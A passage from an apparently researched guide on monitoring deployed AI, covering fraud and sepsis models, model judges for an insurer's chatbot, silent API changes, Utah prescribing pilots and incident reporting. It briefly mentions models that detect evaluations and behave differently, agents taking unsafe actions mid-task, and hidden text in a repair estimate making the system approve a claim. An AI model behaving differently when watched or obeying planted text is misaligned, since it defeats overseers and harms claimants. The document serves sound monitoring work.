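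The same probabilities can be used to estimate the number of each kind of error. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the sums used by NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. For a fraud model, the expected number of missed frauds is the sum of the fraud probabilities of all the claims it did not flag. To get the expected number of wrongly flagged claims, subtract the fraud probability of each flagged claim from one and add up the results. These estimates are useful because accuracy can hide missed frauds. If 4% of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything misses every fraud but is 96% accurate.

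Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose the constant so that average confidence matches accuracy on cases with known answers. But a fraud detector trained mostly on honest claims tends to be overconfident about them and underconfident about fraud, and a single constant can't correct both. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence.

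They tested this on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, using medical and ordinary images, and report 43% less estimation error than the best existing methods on real-world classification. They focused mainly on changes in how the images were made, such as a hospital using a different scanner. Confidence should work best for this kind of change, because a new scanner changes the picture but not the patient's disease.

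*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes another method, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy, then measures the share of new cases above the same threshold. Importance weighting reuses old labelled cases, giving more weight to the kinds that have become common. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that P(y|x) has not changed.

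No calculation can remove the need for such an assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced the threshold method, shows that an estimate that is always right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift, and vice versa. The insurer's fraud model usually flags 800 claims out of 10,000, and 40% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. One month it flags 1,100. If it still flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, fraud must have doubled from 4% to 8% of claims, and about 58% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. But if a flagged claim is just as likely to be fraudulent as before, the share is still 40%. Both explanations fit the 1,100 flags, so the insurer has to investigate some of the claims to find out which is correct.

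Confidence estimates are therefore most useful for deciding where to audit. If average confidence falls for travel claims, adjusters can recheck more of them, as long as they also keep rechecking a random sample of all other claims. Only the random sample would reveal the problem in the third row of the table.

### False alarms across many measures

The insurer might track five measures for each of 20 types of claim. If it tests all 100 every week at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it should expect five false alarms a week, or 260 a year. Suppose instead that two of the 100 have got worse, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. An average week will then bring 1.6 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about three in four alarms will be false.

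The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the measures and test each at 0.05%. The chance of any false alarm in a given week is then at most 5%. But detecting a rise from 2% to 3% on any one measure now takes about 3,650 audits instead of 1,400, and the insurer may not have that many travel claims in a month. The insurer can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. This allows more alarms when there are more real problems.

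In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that formal tests with known error rates should replace the checks hospitals now use to monitor medical AI. They say these checks tend to be manual and sporadic and to rely on averages. They also cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

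Dolin and colleagues distinguish changes in the data from a decline in the model's performance. To detect a decline, they test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that the organisation chooses. They also propose testing whether performance is still above a fixed minimum. The two tests can give different results. If the insurer's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the increase would exceed a tolerance of half a percentage point, but the system would still be below its break-even rate of about 3.7%.

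Another of their tests examines the features of each case together with whether the model got it right. The test could show that the model has become worse on travel claims and better on car claims, even if its average accuracy hasn't changed.

Their position paper compares this approach with three alternatives:

- **Continual learning**, which keeps updating the model, needs a steady supply of correct answers and makes it hard to establish which version made a decision.
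- **Bayesian change-point detection** estimates when a change happened but not which patients it affected.
- **Conformal methods**, which build on guarantees about a model's range of possible answers, can fail when cases are related to each other.

The last objection partly applies to their own proposal, because they assume that the cases within each period are independent. In an epidemic, one patient's illness makes the next patient's more likely. They list this as future work, and regard the shortage of correct answers as an open problem at every stage. They also propose testing performance only after finding a change in the data. An organisation should be careful with this order, because a first test that compared only inputs would miss the fraudsters who imitate safe claims, and the performance test would not follow.

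Few of these methods have been tested in live production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluated it in live production. Another 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

### When a warning prevents the outcome

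The insurer's system doesn't alter what the audits measure, since paying a claim doesn't change whether it was valid. A hospital's warning system can change the outcome it predicts, because staff act on its warnings. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, unless staff treat them early. The model flags 80 of them, along with 120 patients who would not have developed sepsis anyway. Early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80.

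The hospital's records will show 200 warnings, of which only 40 came before a case of sepsis, so the warnings appear to be right 20% of the time. The true figure is 40%, because treatment prevented another 40 cases that the model had correctly predicted. The records also contain only 60 cases of sepsis, of which the model caught 40, so its detection rate appears to be 67% instead of 80%. If treatment had prevented sepsis in every patient the model flagged, none of its warnings would appear correct.

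*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls such a warning a self-defeating prophecy. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the model looks better than it is.

Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts reduce deaths. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced an alert system. Some of the difference may come from other improvements the hospitals made at the same time.

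One solution is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients whose model warnings are hidden from staff. Outcomes in this group show what would happen without the model. If the hospital still calculates the patients' scores, it can also check whether the scores were right. Patients who received a high score but no treatment are a poor substitute for a holdout, because doctors probably had a reason to think they were healthier than their scores indicated.

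*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calculates how large a holdout should be if its outcomes are also used to refit the model. The example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent, in a hypothetical region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years. If the holdout is too small, the next version of the score will be inaccurate for everyone, but each woman in the holdout goes without the benefit of the score. The best size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,100 to 12,400.

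A different algorithm gave a holdout size of 13,300, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost identical (8,164 against 8,172), so the exact size doesn't matter much. The paper's rates imply some tens of extra cases among the women held out. These women would still receive the usual care, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout is often worse, because the errors of a badly updated score then affect the whole population. Their calculation relies on published rates and synthetic data, and nobody held out any real patients.

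Many hospitals would hesitate to withhold a warning that might save a life. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives models of hospital readmission and mortality as cases where a holdout is difficult, and describes methods that try to use the altered records instead. Some of these methods need an assumption about what the model's warnings caused, which the hospital doesn't know.

Before going to such trouble, an organisation could test whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before the model goes live and comparing outcomes between the resulting groups. If the outcome occurs in 20% of one group and 15% of the other, their formula gives about 444 cases per group. However, a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance would take roughly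 twice as many cases. For rates of 20% and 19%, the formula gives about 12,000 per group, even before any such increase. A bank might manage this with small loans, but it is hard to imagine a hospital giving doctors random predictions about seriously ill patients.

### Sepsis alerts since the start of COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, illustrates several of these problems. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts after nurses reported getting too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

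Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That could explain the higher share, but not the higher number of alerts.

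The nurses were right about the number of alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the model had become less accurate. Even accurate alerts could have been a burden at that time, and the usual response to a sepsis alert is designed for bacterial infections and may not suit COVID-19. The hospital therefore had a good reason to switch the alerts off without first proving that the model had declined.

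A standard drift measure, the population stability index (PSI), might not have prompted the same decision. With patients split into two bins, those with an alert and those without, a rise from 9% to 21% in the share with an alert gives a PSI of 0.12. By the usual rule of thumb, that is worth investigating but well short of a large shift.

Later studies measured the original model's accuracy and found it poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time before sepsis began was zero minutes.

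Timing can also make a model look better than it is. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Its predictions had relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried. Audits of warning systems should therefore count only warnings that came early enough to give staff new information.

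Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to the company. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The old version ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients using the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84.

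The new version was better at every site, but no single alert threshold suited them all. To catch 60% of cases, one health system would need a threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who set off an alert developed sepsis. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 scores for each one that preceded sepsis within four hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and to silence repeat alerts.

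The new version's alerts were live during the evaluation, so they may have affected the results. Early treatment could have prevented some cases, which would make the model look worse. The alerts could also have made the model look better, because the study's definition of sepsis required that a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition is counted as a correct prediction. The rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, which suggests that neither effect was large, though they could also have cancelled each other out.

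## Monitoring generative models and agents

Suppose the invented insurer adds an assistant that talks to claimants. It runs on a rented language model and can look up policies, open claims and book repairs. An automatic payment is either right or wrong, but a question such as "Does my policy cover the ceiling?" has many good answers, and some bad answers read just as well. The assistant may also answer the same question differently each time, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

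Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks conclude in *AI Assurance* (2026) that no test can prove a generative model or agent correct. They treat testing as a way to reduce risk continuously, with one good result at release counting as weak evidence and good results over many weeks as much stronger evidence.

Agents, which are models that use tools over several steps, can also fail in the middle of a task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 82% of the time. The final reply may not reveal the failure. Naveed and colleagues list loops, unnecessary tool calls, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action. The insurer's assistant might open three duplicate claims and then truthfully tell the claimant that a plumber is coming on Tuesday.

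The methods for catching such failures are new. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 38 of which deal only with generative AI, but most of the evidence comes from vendors and other non-academic sources. The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted had not settled how much of the work to automate.

### What a trace records

A trace is a record of the steps a system took to handle one request. For the insurer's assistant, it would contain the claimant's message, the versions of the prompt and the model, the documents the search returned, each tool call with its inputs and result, the time and cost of each step, and the final reply.

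For example, a claimant asks about a burst pipe. The assistant finds last year's policy and answers that the damage is covered, which is also true this year. A check of the reply would find nothing wrong, but the trace shows the outdated document, which could lead to a wrong answer if the next claimant asks about a clause that has changed. After a wrong reply, the trace shows whether the model misread the right clause or the search failed to return it and needs fixing.

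### Rerunning a fixed test set

The insurer collects 200 real questions, removes personal details, and asks adjusters to list what a good reply must and must not contain. Software checks anything with a definite answer, such as the amount of an excess or whether the assistant opened exactly one claim. A person or another model grades the rest. Every night the insurer sends the questions through the live system, with the same prompt, documents and tools that claimants get, except that the tools write to a dummy database.

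Some failures are due to chance. If each question has a 95% chance of passing, about ten will fail on an ordinary night, and anywhere from four to 16 failures is normal. To check whether a particular question has become a problem, the insurer can ask it ten times. If it passed every time last month and passes only six times now, something has probably changed.

Repeating the test gives a better measurement of performance on those 200 questions but no information about any others. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on the net value of deployed language models, therefore recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh set that reflects recent changes in use. The questions should also look like ordinary traffic. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect an evaluation, so they may behave differently during one.

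### Grading real conversations with a model judge

A test set contains only the questions that somebody thought to include, so the insurer also samples real conversations. A model judge, which is a language model with written grading instructions, reads each sampled reply and flags those that seem to fail. People then check a random sample of the flagged replies and another of the unflagged ones, because the flagged replies alone cannot reveal failures that the judge missed.

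These checks give the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of bad replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good replies it passes. Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity (0.8) and specificity (0.95) as the insurer's fraud model, and it flags 8% of replies.

| Invented sample of 1,000 replies | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 32 | 8 | 40 |
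| Good replies | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| **All replies** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The true failure rate is 4%, half of what the judge reported. The insurer can work this out without knowing the rows of the table. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With p for the share of replies that the judge flags:

true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

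The raw figure also understates change, as it did with the fraud model. If the true failure rate doubled, the share of replies flagged would rise only from 8% to 11%. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. At a true rate of 0.5%, the insurer's judge would still flag about 5.4% of replies, more than ten times the true rate.

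The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the human checks behind it. If people checked 100 good replies, the standard error of the specificity is about two percentage points. One standard error either way, from 93% to 97%, would put the true failure rate anywhere from 1.4% to 6.5%. With 1,000 good replies, the range for the failure rate shrinks to about 3% to 5%. With a poor judge, the denominator of the formula approaches zero and the correction becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If sensitivity is 0.5 and specificity is 0.6, a change of one percentage point in the share of replies flagged would move the corrected rate by ten points.

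The same paper describes an alternative that starts from the failure rate in the human labels and uses the judge to adjust it. If people find failures in 4% of 500 replies, and the judge flags 8% of those 500 but 10% of the whole week's replies, the estimate is 4% + λ(10% − 8%). The analyst chooses the weight λ to reduce the uncertainty. With a λ of 0.5, the estimate would be 5%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of the usual correction. People labelled 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not, and GPT-5.4 reproduced their labels with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming that its error rates were the same throughout. The insurer would make a similar assumption if it measured its judge on questions about car claims and then used it on medical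 ones. The insurer should measure the judge again whenever the assistant, the grading instructions or the judge's own model changes.

### How reliable model judges are

Models have done well as raters in some recent tests. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. Soundness was the only criterion on which the model's scores matched the experts' less closely than the experts' scores matched one another.

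But agreement depends on whose ratings the judge has to match. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's did. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The insurer therefore has to decide whether a good reply is one that satisfies adjusters or one that claimants can understand, and then measure its judge against that group's ratings.

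Specialist subjects seem harder for models to judge. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked models to repeat comparisons that medical specialists had already made. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which tool was best but ranked the others differently. Average correlations were 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and pooling several judges gave −0.067, no better than chance. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another but not with the human annotators. So adding a second and third judge may give an organisation more confidence without making the grades more accurate.

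Correlations also don't measure how many real faults the judge finds, which matters most for monitoring. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured this on their company's product, an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They simulated conversations with the agent and had people read the full transcripts. In one batch, the automatic check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but the readers confirmed 23 defects.

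The missed faults tended to span several turns. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that grades only the tone of the last reply would not catch the mistake if the order contained milk.

The judge's notes were better than its verdicts. It recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described faulty confirmations or a wrong basket. But its form had only three headings (the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes blocked a release, because the release check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Much of the failure therefore came from the form and the software around the judge, which are easy to fix. The statistical correction can't help here, because a check that never flags anything gives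 a result of zero whether the true failure rate is 1% or 20%.

### Retries, edits and abandoned conversations

Users' behaviour provides evidence from every conversation, including the great majority that nobody rates. The insurer can count how often claimants rephrase a question, ask for a person or leave halfway, and measure how much of a drafted letter an adjuster rewrites before sending it. It compares each figure with the baseline for the same kind of request, since people ask more follow-up questions about a house fire than about a cracked phone.

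Each of these signs is ambiguous. A claimant who leaves after one reply may have got the answer or given up. An adjuster may stop editing drafts because the drafts have improved or because there is less time to edit them. So when a count changes, the insurer should read perhaps 50 of the conversations behind it before deciding what the change means.

Some of these signs also add costs. Abbas and colleagues add the expected cost of retries, human review and failures to the price of a first answer. Suppose a reply costs $0.05, 10% of requests need a second reply, and 4% go to an adjuster, whose ten-minute review costs $8.33. The average request then costs $0.39, before counting any failures. If the share that goes to adjusters rises to 8%, the average cost rises to $0.72 even though the supplier's price has not changed, so a manager who watched only the bill for the model would miss the increase.

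### Comparing two versions

Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple statistic for updates:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t produces for it, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests whose outcome type changes from one version to the next.

The insurer runs both versions on 500 test requests and gets a different outcome for 30, so D, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 6%. Totals could have hidden these changes. For example, the number of referrals stays the same if 15 requests that used to go to an adjuster now get an answer and 15 others move the opposite way. The comparison also identifies the 30 requests that staff need to read. Some of the changes may be improvements, so a high D is a reason to review them before deciding whether to reject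 the update.

Because outputs vary, the insurer should first run the old version twice and compare it with itself. If the outcome differs for 4% of requests, a D of 6% is much less striking. The 500 test requests probably include more difficult cases than ordinary traffic does, so 6% is not the share of claimants who will notice a difference. D also does not measure changes in what an answer contains. If both versions answer a question about the excess but the new one gives the wrong amount, that request adds nothing to D, so the insurer still needs to grade the replies.

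### Models that change without notice

A supplier may change a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, a new system prompt (the supplier's standing instructions) and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The customer sees only the replies, so the paper treats detection as a statistical test of whether the parameters have changed.

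*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, the share of prime numbers that the model labelled as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that a change in behaviour does not by itself show a loss of capability. Every number in the test was prime, and neither version was much good at the task, since the March version tended to answer "prime" for any number and the June version tended to answer "composite".

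The reply is right about capability, but a change in behaviour alone may cause problems for a deployer. The June version also added formatting marks around the code it wrote, which would break any program that ran the code directly. Abbas and colleagues still cite the study as evidence that behaviour can drift between releases even as overall capability improves.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities can shift when the model changes, even if its reply stays the same. Each check requested only one piece of text, and the researchers put the yearly cost at $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

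They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services, about one in seven. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The method does not show whether a change made the model worse, and many changes may have been harmless. It also works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. If the provider does not, the insurer has to rely on its nightly test set.

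Many suppliers sell dated versions of their models, and a customer can pin its system to one so that a new release does not replace it automatically. It is worth pinning both the assistant and the judge, since otherwise the insurer can't tell which of them has changed. But a model with the same parameters can still behave differently, because the provider also chooses the precision, software and hardware it runs on. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Pinning would not have prevented the server faults behind Anthropic's quality problems in 2025, either.

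A pinned version is available only until the supplier retires it, and Badagi and colleagues warn that the customer does not control the date. The insurer's contract should set a notice period long enough to test a replacement and specify whether a new system prompt or lower precision counts as a change. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would give the insurer full control over the timing, but its own engineers would have to maintain it.

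### Reading conversations without exposing people

Most of these methods work better when someone reads what claimants wrote. But claimants write about injuries, debts and divorces to get a claim paid, not to help the insurer test its software. Traces are more sensitive than the chat itself because they may include the medical report that the assistant looked up. Removing names only partly protects claimants, because one sentence about an unusual accident could identify the person. With a model judge, fewer staff read the conversations, but if the judge is a rented model, another company receives the text.

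The insurer can limit the harm by keeping samples small, restricting who may open them, and deleting full traces after a few weeks while keeping the counts. It can also study conversations in bulk. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups that involve too few people and checks for any remaining private information. Analysts see each group's description and how common it is, so they can notice uses that nobody predicted.

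The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare problems. If the insurer dropped every group with fewer than 50 claimants, a fault that affected 30 people who speak the same minority language would not appear. Each stage may also add errors, because the analyst reads a model's description of summaries that a model wrote. Bulk analysis is therefore a good way to find out what people use the assistant for, but estimating how often it is wrong still requires somebody to read a random sample.

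### Utah's prescribing pilot

An organisation can read everything at first, when a system has few users, and then read less as evidence accumulates. A pilot in Utah follows this pattern. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched an app there that uses AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app prescribes only topical treatments, chooses from approved options and does not treat severe acne.

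ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's plan. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (The two accounts differ on the timing: ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.)

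These are small numbers for a safety test. If the true rate of serious harm is r, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when r is about 3%, so a first stage with no serious harm can't rule out a rate near 3%. With 500 patients and no serious harm, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An acne cream is unlikely to cause serious harm that often, so it's a sensible place to start, but the same plan would be much too weak for a drug where one serious error in 200 patients was unacceptable.

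The agreement target is also loose. If each patient gets one prescription, an app with a true agreement rate of 93% would have about a 30% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. But physicians who see a recommendation before deciding for themselves may accept it too readily, and Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that both experts and novices over-rely on automated suggestions. In a stricter test, some of the physicians would choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

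The Utah Department of Commerce has set higher targets for another company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Before Legion can move to monthly random samples, it must reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

A third pilot shows how much such a figure can depend on the method of review. Doctronic's AI renews nearly 200 common medications, and ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its decisions to renew, or 97% after a second physician's review. The system would meet Nolla's 95% target only with the second review, so a plan should specify in advance how to count disputed cases. Reducing review can also take longer than a company hopes. After about three months, Doctronic's system still needed a practitioner's authorisation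 for every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Utah's contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lasts 12 months and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. Nolla must de-identify individual patient records before outside auditors use them to validate the results. Its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm the AI causes.

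By the third stage, most prescriptions will go out without review. If the app then issued 2,000 a month and made a dangerous mistake in four of them, a 10% sample would include at least one of the four only about a third of the time. The other safeguard, reviewing every side effect, works only if patients report them.

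## Collecting reports from users and affected people

User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, sometimes long before an audit would find them. But people report only what they notice and think worth the trouble, so the number of reports does not show how many errors occurred. Different people use different channels, and an organisation that offers only one will miss some problems.

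### Channels and what they capture

A claimant can rate a reply from the insurer's assistant in a second, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings are easy to count, but a thumbs-down gives no reason, and a claimant may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that sounds helpful. A "report a problem" button asks for a description and can attach the conversation, so engineers can see what happened. Complaints to the support desk also come from people who never found the button. These complaints tend to be about consequences, such as a payment too small to cover a repair, and may not mention the AI. Support staff therefore need to check whether the system handled the claim and record the answer.

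When someone appeals a decision, a human reviewer usually decides the case again, which gives the organisation a second opinion to compare with the system's. But few people appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private US health plans that can require approval before treatment. Only 11.5% of the plans' refusals led to an appeal in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so the plans fully or partly reversed about 9% of all refusals.

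The true share of wrong refusals could be much higher than 9%, because some people with good cases never appeal. It is probably lower than 80.7%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A plan could estimate the share by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives lower success rates for appeals, 67% for the same type of plan and 47% for Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes. Neither set of figures separates decisions made with AI from the rest.

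Outside researchers look for faults on purpose. One might discover that hidden text in a repair estimate makes the insurer's system approve the claim. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops were also unsure whether to report a model's bad behaviour and a security hole to the same place. The insurer can avoid this confusion by publishing one address and sorting the reports itself. It should also promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, a protection that Longpre and colleagues consider essential.

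Public incident databases gather failures from many organisations. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries are typically news events. The insurer can learn from them what has gone wrong elsewhere, but an error such as underpaying a claimant by $200 is unlikely to make the news and so unlikely to be included.

### People who never use the system

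Ratings and in-product buttons collect reports only from users. An AI system may also affect people who don't use it, such as a loan applicant it scores, a patient whose doctor uses it to write notes, or the family of someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day. In the insurer's case, the other driver in a car accident may lose money because of the system's decision, but has no account with the insurer and no reason to open its app.

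These people can't report a system they don't know about. The insurer's decision letters should therefore state that software made or influenced the decision and explain how to challenge it by phone or post, without an account. The insurer should also accept reports from relatives and advisers, since the person affected may be ill or may not speak the language well.

Even someone who knows about the system may be unable to tell whether it treated them unfairly, because a single loan refusal looks the same whether or not other people with similar finances were approved. Somebody therefore has to put the reports together, and Dai, Raji and colleagues describe three candidates: the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency. The maker can investigate and repair a fault quickly, but it can ignore the reports. An outsider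 can apply pressure but knows little beyond what people report.

The Mozilla Foundation, a US non-profit, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendation algorithm.

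### What a usable report contains

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that they usually can't fix a problem without knowing the model, its version, where the person was, and whether they reached the model through a website, an app or another company's product. Of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

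The insurer can keep its form short by having software fill in most of it.

| Part of the report | Invented example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2, with the March prompt | Software |
| Time and place | 5 March, 14:10, phone app, Ohio | Software |
| Input | A question about water damage to a ceiling | Software, if the claimant agrees |
| Output | A reply that the policy covers it | Software, if the claimant agrees |
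| Harm | The claimant hired a builder and now owes $3,200 | Claimant |
| Contact | An email address, or nothing | Claimant |

People who phone or write will rarely know the version of the system, but staff can find it from the date. Anonymous reporting may encourage people who fear that a complaint will count against their claim, though the insurer cannot ask them follow-up questions.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems, after consulting 49 experts. The form has six required fields and adds others only where they apply. It first asks whether harm has already happened, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing the material, even as evidence, may be a crime.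 The form can also send one report to several developers and databases, which is useful when the same flaw affects several companies' models. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes. There is no evidence yet that the form brings in more reports or leads to faster repairs.

### Sorting and answering reports

The insurer should acknowledge each report at once, with a reference number and a date for a reply. Staff then look for anyone who needs help immediately, such as a family left without heating by a wrong refusal. Next, they group the reports that seem to share a cause. Ten reports of the same wrong excess probably come from one fault, though if one person sends ten reports about different things, each may describe a separate fault.

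The reply should explain what staff found, even if nothing will change. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists reasons medical staff do not report problems, including fear of blame, uncertainty about what to report, and a belief that reporting achieves nothing. Claimants who never hear back may also conclude that reporting is pointless.

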